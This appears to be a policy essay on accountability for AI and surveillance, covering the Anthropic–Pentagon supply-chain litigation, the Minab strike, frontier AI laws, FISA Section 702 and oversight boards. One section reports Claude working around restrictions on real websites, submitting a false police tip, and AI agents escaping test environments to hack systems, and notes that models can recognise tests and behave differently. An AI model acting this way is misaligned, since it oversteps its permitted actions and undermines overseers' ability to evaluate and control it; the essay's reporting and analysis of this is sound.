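The laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this wording means covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit majority considered this a form of manipulation.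 According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the company's good intentions were irrelevant and that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

Both rulings could be right on the definitions alone, but the majority's reading is very broad, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and should likewise mean deliberate deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements suggested a narrower purpose.

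The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Katsas answered that the military would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train, and that the company's restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one case the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

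The two courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about whether it had caused the government's actions. The majority argued, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and still won the $200 million agreement, and that the department acted only after the company rejected the clause. In reply to a similar argument, Lin said that the contract restrictions had also been in place for two years without any complaint about security.

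Each argument rules out a possible cause because it had not changed. But Anthropic's refusal became final just as the dispute became public in February 2026, so the timing fits both explanations. Lin had better evidence of motive in Michael's memo, which attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The two cases also differed in scope. Lin reviewed a ban that extended to the housing finance agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and an order to contractors that the government's own lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Concern about military software could explain that exclusion, but it can't explain measures as broad as the ones Lin reviewed.

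On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

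### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's supporters credit it with refusing to help a government watch its own citizens. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's prohibition would hardly have constrained the military. But legality is a weak limit when the executive interprets the law in secret. Government lawyers and a secret court had approved the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden exposed, but an appeals court found in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it.

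The government's supporters argue that an unelected company is trying to overrule an elected government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that military missions depend on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had once proposed that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is accurate, the proposal would have given a company whose chief executive voters cannot remove a say in urgent military decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the defense secretary must balance the competing risks.

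The democratic objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic for refusing to sell on the Pentagon's terms. The penalty made restraint, not misconduct, less profitable. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect. Henderson warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and risking a similar label.

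Anthropic's resistance also protected people less than its supporters suggest. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so its prohibition on surveillance of Americans depended on the military's honesty. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. The Americans who would be affected by such surveillance had no part in either negotiation, and Anthropic could have dropped its terms at any time without asking them.

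### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the military was still using Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active conflict.

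Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and choose targets, enabled the US military to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the Iran war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The average pace of about one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school, because many people would have been working at once.

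Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and says humans make the final decisions (Fox News). The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November.

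These statements could all be true. If an old record listed the building as a military site, Claude could have summarised the record correctly, Maven could have displayed it as designed, and an officer could have approved the strike. The fault would then lie with whoever failed to update the record, whoever ignored the warnings, or whoever set a pace that left too little time to check, and fixing the software would not prevent the same mistake.

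To find out what happened, an investigator would need the dates of the images, Maven's logs, the requests that users sent to Claude and the names of the officers who approved the target. The military has the best access to all of this. Anthropic plausibly does not know what happened, since it cannot see the military's requests, but this arrangement also spares the company from having to explain what its model did. Congress or a court could demand the records. The families in Minab cannot vote in American elections, and they would have great difficulty suing the military in American courts.

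The new AI laws would not help them much either. The EU's law exempts military AI, and California's law on frontier developers excludes lawful federal activity from the catastrophic risks it covers.

### Laws for frontier developers

American states have moved faster than Congress to regulate the companies that train the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the laws in New York, California and Illinois, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law in more detail. EU rules apply to any developer that offers its models in the EU.

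| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| EU, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models, report serious incidents without undue delay |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
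| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's law lets a developer write its own safety framework and then holds the company to it. This makes compliance easier to judge, but a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of large developers. Its auditors, like those who audit platforms, may examine the wrong things.

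Fines under the state laws are small relative to the revenue of large developers. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's safety duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. If a developer had a one-in-ten chance of paying, the deterrence model implies that a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $100,000 to it, though bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

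Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

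### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

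In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did not mislead detectives. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

California's law was already in force, but its 15-day reporting deadline probably did not apply. The deadline covers "critical safety incidents", which mainly involve deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and so do not include a false tip in a spam folder. The deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. New York's 72-hour deadline was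 not yet in force and has a similar weakness, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

These limits are defensible, because a regulator that received a report every time an AI agent filled in the wrong form might miss the serious ones. But minor incidents can reveal a serious weakness. A model that gets around a restriction to send a harmless tip might get around another to do something dangerous. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

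European regulators could ask questions without first showing that anyone had been harmed. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, a more serious matter than the false tip. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

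Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research on a model before its developer puts it on the market. This argument is reasonable for an unreleased model but weak for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had been selling since October 2025. If the exemption covers every internal test, regulators will have the least power over the models that companies consider too dangerous to release.

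The Commission asked its questions after the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. A developer that had kept quiet about similar incidents might have faced no inquiry. Similarly, platforms that disclose more influence operations tend to attract more blame. Regulators can reduce the advantage of staying quiet by punishing concealment more heavily than promptly reported incidents, but they first need a way to detect concealment.

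### Scoring AI governance

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements, including sentencing software in American courts, the regulation of AI medical devices and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities, including accountability. The paper uses Bovens's definition of accountability, and rates an arrangement as strong only if every part of that definition works in practice.

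Medical device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets the top rating for accountability. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they can sell a device, a public database records reported harms, and advisory committees can question the evidence. The FDA can also order a recall or withdraw its permission to sell. Sentencing software is rated "strained" because trade secrets block access to information and there is no regular forum where developers must explain an error, although some jurisdictions have restricted or abandoned the tools.

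Oversight of frontier developers in the October case was incomplete by the same test. The information came from Anthropic, and the police could criticise the company but not punish it. The Commission could demand answers and impose a fine, but had not yet shown that it would.

Rost also argues that laws relying mainly on disclosure will become less effective as AI systems become more capable. A court can order a company to disclose how a simple sentencing tool works, and any statistician can then check it. But recent frontier models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a regulator with complete access to a model may still misjudge it.

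The evidence for this pattern is limited. Working alone, Rost chose the cases, developed the framework and assigned all 36 ratings. Rost recommends that other researchers repeat the exercise and acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weak institutions. Voluntary commitments may score badly because companies designed them to be voluntary, regardless of how capable their models are.

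Rost's ratings of medical devices and sentencing software favour the institutional explanation. Rost considers medical AI harder for its overseers to evaluate than sentencing software, yet rates its accountability higher, because Congress gave the FDA the power to demand evidence and remove products. Questions about Minab also remain unanswered more because of records the Pentagon has not released than because Claude is hard to understand.

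## Proposed institutions for restoring accountability

Many proposals for restoring accountability are meant to get information out of organisations that would rather keep it, such as the Pentagon, which holds the records that could explain the Minab strike. Others would give somebody the power to question officials and executives, judge their conduct or impose a penalty. Few proposals repair more than one or two of these steps, so a reform can work as intended and still leave a gap in accountability.

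### Insiders, contracts and notices to legislatures

Christopher Wylie, Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen supplied much of what the public knows about Facebook's political role. Employees who speak out can lose money. Zhang turned down about $64,000 in severance pay because accepting it meant promising not to disparage the company. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists published them.

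Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate and give employees somewhere to take their evidence. The American securities regulator also pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Such laws need no new body and little money, and they make it more likely that someone detects misconduct. But their coverage is narrow. Haugen complained to the securities regulator that Facebook had misled investors, because that agency protects investors. California's law on frontier developers protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law. It would probably not protect an engineer who learned that a police customer was using a model to track protesters. California's general whistleblower law would help the engineer only if the tracking was illegal.

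Governments can also demand information when they buy technology. A contract can require complete logs, outside audits and a right to cancel, which the hypothetical city with the face-recognition cameras lacked. Oakland and San Francisco went further and required elected officials to approve surveillance technology before the police could use it. But the rule depended on political support, and in March 2024 San Francisco's voters let the police try new tools for a year before seeking approval. Governments can also use purchasing rules to remove safeguards, as with Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, which Anthropic refused.

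A statute is harder for an official to rewrite than a contract. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, proposes widening the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records on individuals, and adding independent oversight. The history of ICE's ELITE app suggests that oversight matters at least as much as wider coverage, because the law already required a privacy assessment that the government never published.

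Secret military operations need a different form of oversight, because a public report could endanger them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for offensive cyber operations in which software can act without a human approving each attack. Within 72 hours of authorising a system that might affect civilian infrastructure, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets. The notice would describe the target and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that reviewers had assessed whether the harm was proportionate. The committee could then question the reviewers privately. Inventing a written assurance is easier than keeping a false story consistent among several people under repeated questioning.

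Existing committees and their budgets would do the work, but most committees could not lawfully receive the notice. Of the six that Malik and colleagues examined, only the American intelligence committees could, and only for covert action:

- Britain's committee may examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of anything ongoing.
- Australia's may not review particular operations at all, whether past, current or planned.
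- France's may not see current operations or the instructions behind them.
- Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the army's cyber forces.
- India's has no legal right to classified briefings.

In several of these countries, the same law gives legislators access to secrets but not to live operations. Malik and colleagues think legislators gained that access by promising not to interfere in live operations. In the United States, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of an operation to kill or capture a particular person, but it can cover three months of offensive cyber operations in one briefing. Malik and colleagues suggest amending that briefing rule. For live operations, they recommend Canada's approach, which lets a minister postpone a review while an operation continues but requires the minister to give reasons and to allow the review when the operation ends.

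The team based its count of one in six on its own reading of the statutes, though three separate runs of a language model produced the same total. The case for the remedy is weaker. Two of the three past operations in the paper were Russian and Chinese, and no notification law would make those legislatures independent. The third was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which according to the paper no congressional committee heard about before its release. An executive could also avoid the duty by never formally finding that a system qualifies, so Malik and colleagues would have the authorisation itself trigger it. The proposal covers cyber operations, so it would not have led to a notice about Minab.

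### Watchdogs that the president can dismiss

Inspectors general investigate American federal agencies from the inside. The president or the head of the agency appoints them, Congress funds them, and they can subpoena documents but cannot punish anyone. They have a good record of finding facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications after hearing only the government's side.

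Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged the complaint credible and told Congress that it existed, and Trump fired the inspector general the following April. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts how Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government at the start of his second term. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She declined to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

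The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was supposed to be better protected. Judge Reggie Walton's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes it as an independent, nonpartisan board of experts that checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and Congress funds it. Members can read classified files but cannot order an agency to stop anything. In 2014 the Board reported that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis and had made no concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation it examined. Snowden's leak had come first, so the limits that Congress imposed in 2015 were not due to the Board alone, but the Board could check the government's claims of success against secret files.

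In early 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. The Board needs three members for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and Judge Walton ruled in their favour that May, reasoning that dismissal at will would make members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

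In that decision, issued in late June 2026, the Supreme Court held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The privacy board's case was still open on 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence. Courts are still deciding how broadly the ruling applies. Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, describes a hearing on 17 November about removals at two obscure boards.

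Meanwhile, the Board has kept publishing. In April 2026, under rules for periods without a quorum, its staff issued a report that praised Section 702, a surveillance law, and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the Board's initials and Williams's first name. The report may still be accurate, but outsiders can no longer learn much from it.

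Suppose there is an even chance that officials are abusing a programme. A secure board would report abuse four times in five when it exists, and never invents any. If that board publishes a favourable report, the chance of abuse falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If fear of dismissal means that the board would report abuse only one time in five, the same favourable report lowers the chance only to

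(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

A president who can fire the watchdog therefore also loses something, because a government that has behaved well can no longer prove it.

Defenders of the removal power reply that unelected officials whom nobody can dismiss are not accountable either, whereas voters can remove a president. This argument is serious for agencies that write rules and impose fines, but much weaker for a board that only reads files and reports on them. MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025) summarises a brief in which eleven lawmakers argued that Congress had deliberately rebuilt the Board outside the White House's control. Congress could move it further away by placing it in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves 15 years and can lose the post only through action by Congress. The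 executive might then refuse to hand over its files, and a congressional majority friendly to the president might not demand them.

### The surveillance court and Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect what Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search the collected communications for a particular American without a warrant.

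The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of eleven federal judges whom the chief justice selects. Once a year it reviews the government's procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court can order the government to correct those procedures. It doesn't approve individual targets, which would mean about 32,000 a year for each judge, or 87 a day. The court can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, but it depends largely on the agencies to report their own violations.

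Congress has set an expiry date for Section 702 at every renewal, which forces the agencies to defend the law each time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. On 11 June 2026 the House rejected an extension, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. Collection continued because the court had already approved another year of it in March, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and that approval remains valid after the law lapses. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

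The leadership of the intelligence agencies affected the vote. Sledge reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as temporary head of the office that coordinates the agencies. Some of that support has returned. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wants to finish before then because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal.

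The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search foreign-intelligence data for information about Americans. A proposal to require one failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, so the improper searches affected people on both sides of American politics.

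| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | more than 57,000 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number of searches had roughly halved before Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law in April 2024, so the statute can't explain the whole decline. The lower number also makes warrants more practical, because a court would face about 20 FBI requests a day, compared with 327 at the 2022 rate. Officials answer that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That supports collecting the data but doesn't show that the FBI needs to search it without a judge's approval. Their better objection is that agents often search to find out whether an American is a spy or a spy's victim, before they have probable cause. A warrant rule would also not protect foreigners.

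In 2018 the Supreme Court required the police to get a warrant for long-term location records from phone companies, but agencies have continued to buy similar records from data brokers, which collect and resell personal information. The House passed a bill against this in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter in which Demand Progress and 26 other groups opposed the defence-bill plan and asked Congress to close the data-broker loophole. Opponents of such a restriction find it strange to forbid the police to buy what any advertiser can, although the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

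### Oversight boards and users' votes

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to judge a platform from outside both the company and the state. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by a founding member of the Board, describes how it works. The Board has 21 members from every inhabited continent. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Meta must follow its rulings on individual cases, as it did when the Board restored an anti-scam video that Taiwanese authorities had posted. The Board's wider recommendations are not binding, and Meta alone funds the trust that pays for the Board.

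The Board cannot force Meta to answer questions. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions and the company refused to answer seven. That autumn, after Haugen's documents exposed a programme that exempted prominent users from the ordinary rules, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming when asked about it. The Board mostly reviews posts rather than the ranking system that determines how many people see them. When Meta cut back its moderation in 2025, the Board could only criticise the decision.

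The essay nevertheless recommends that other technology companies, including AI developers, create such boards. It cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company's chief scientist had said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The essay proposes a "third way" in which oversight boards work alongside charities, academic laboratories and user councils. The boards would choose their own members, issue binding decisions, anticipate risks and publish what the company did in response. An industry-wide fund would pay for the boards so that no single company could withdraw their funding.

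An industry-wide fund would remove the most obvious means of capture, though the industry as a whole could still underfund it. A harder problem is that the essay would have the system answer "only to the public interest", which is not a forum and cannot question anyone. Laboratories and charities would still depend on companies for data, except where a law like the Digital Services Act entitles them to it. The essay cites a study of 52 American companies as evidence that accountability benefits companies. Those with formal structures for managing social risks had steadier share prices, but steadier companies may be more likely to set up such structures.

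*The Enterprise of Platform Governance Development* (Gowder, 2023) proposes bringing outsiders into platform companies' decisions. Gowder compares platforms to weak states. When a state cannot control piracy off its coast, other countries may help it build a coastguard, because they can't patrol the waters well themselves. Platforms likewise can see everything that users post, but their lawyers and engineers in California often cannot tell what a post means in Kenya, and employees whose bonuses depend on growth may not want to know. Governments could require seats for outsiders on company boards, give them a veto over some decisions, or buy shares and vote them on the outsiders' behalf. European law already entitles workers to information and consultation about major changes to how their work is organised.

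This might have helped in Myanmar, where people who understood the threats on Facebook had no power over the company. Gowder limits the argument to harms that also hurt a platform in the long run, such as fraud and viral falsehoods. When a company profits from the harm, as when it collects data to target advertisements, Gowder thinks the law should compel it to stop. Much of the surveillance that worries critics falls into this second category.

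Facebook once let users vote on its policies. In December 2012 about 88 per cent of voters opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Fewer than 700,000 of its billion users had taken part, and Facebook had promised to be bound by the result only if 30 per cent did, so it made the changes. Low turnout also makes capture easy, since a party or government could organise enough supporters to win the seats reserved for users. A smaller council, with members drawn by lot and paid for their time, would be harder to capture, but nobody has tried one with a veto over a large platform.

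### What a new Congress could do

Most of these bodies can embarrass a company or an official but can't impose a penalty. *Pull the Plug on Technofascism Before It Reboots* (Maréchal 2026), written two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, urges them to investigate the administration and the technology companies that work with it. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. Maréchal does not expect Trump's Justice Department to prosecute anyone, but thinks the evidence could support state prosecutions and private lawsuits, which can impose liability without the president's agreement. The department also decides whether to prosecute witnesses who defy Congress, so the committees may get more from companies than from officials.

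Maréchal also wants laws that reduce the industry's power, but doesn't expect a president who would sign them until 2029. These laws would raise taxes on the richest people and companies, strengthen competition law, and limit the concentration of media ownership. A privacy law would let companies collect only the data they need and use them only for the stated purpose. Of these reforms, the privacy law bears most directly on political control, because a ruler can't seize or buy records that no company kept. Maréchal would also change how companies are run, because some founders own shares with extra votes that prevent other shareholders from removing them.

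These proposals have no track record yet, and the investigations risk looking like retribution. Maréchal insists that accountability is not retribution, but also calls the targets "technofascists" before any hearing. Voters who supported Trump will have little reason to trust the findings unless the committees publish their evidence and examine Democratic officials who bought the same tools.

### Speech and public opinion

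People who fear state control of speech object much less to warrants, contract logs and whistleblower laws, which give the state no say over what anyone posts, than to a regulator that judges political content. A government that votes shares in a platform might also gain a say over posts. The Just Security essay favours strong oversight of companies but criticises as excessive Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying, and the bans Indonesia and Malaysia placed on the chatbot Grok over sexualised fake images. It recommends testing every such sanction for legality, necessity and proportionality.

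The Slaughter decision makes the objection stronger in the United States. It arose from the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that fined Facebook $5 billion. If Congress gave the commission authority over platforms' political content, the president could dismiss any commissioner who used it in a way he disliked. Laws that courts enforce through private lawsuits would be safer.

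The public appears to share some of this distrust of governments. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports on a 2024 survey in the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain, Brazil, Argentina, Japan and South Korea. In every country a majority, between 51 and 70 per cent, wanted social media, video, messaging and search companies to have more responsibility than the national government for deciding what content to allow. Support for company responsibility was weaker for generative AI. In Britain 50 per cent wanted the government to have the greater responsibility, and in the United States and Germany slightly more people chose the government than chose companies.

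Most people in all eight countries also wanted platforms held responsible for showing users false information. For social media, 80 per cent of people on the left and 65 per cent on the right agreed. The two answers are compatible, since people may want a company to write its own rules and somebody else to hold it responsible for the results. The Reuters Institute offered only companies and governments as answers to its question about content rules, so the survey cannot show whether people would prefer courts, independent regulators or oversight boards.

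| Step | Proposal | Evidence so far | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Whistleblower protection | Insiders exposed Cambridge Analytica's data and Facebook's internal research | Covers too few employees and subjects |
| Information | Purchasing rules | Some cities require approval, and San Francisco has loosened its rule | Buyers can also demand fewer safeguards |
| Information and questioning | 72-hour notice to legislatures | Untried, and at most one of six committees could receive it | Governments avoid classing systems as covered |
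| Questioning | Inspectors general | Found errors that the surveillance court had missed | Dismissal by the president |
| Questioning and judgment | US privacy board | Influential report in 2014, no quorum since early 2025 | Dismissal by the president |
| Judgment | Warrants to search for Americans or buy their data | FBI searches fell without a warrant rule, which remains untested | Slower investigations, no protection for foreigners |
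| Judgment | Oversight boards | Meta obeys rulings on individual posts | The company controls the money and the information |
| Judgment and consequences | Users' seats, votes and vetoes | Facebook's 2012 vote failed for lack of turnout | Organised groups or governments take the seats |
| Consequences | Congressional investigations, privacy and competition laws | Maréchal's programme is untried | Partisan use, presidential veto |
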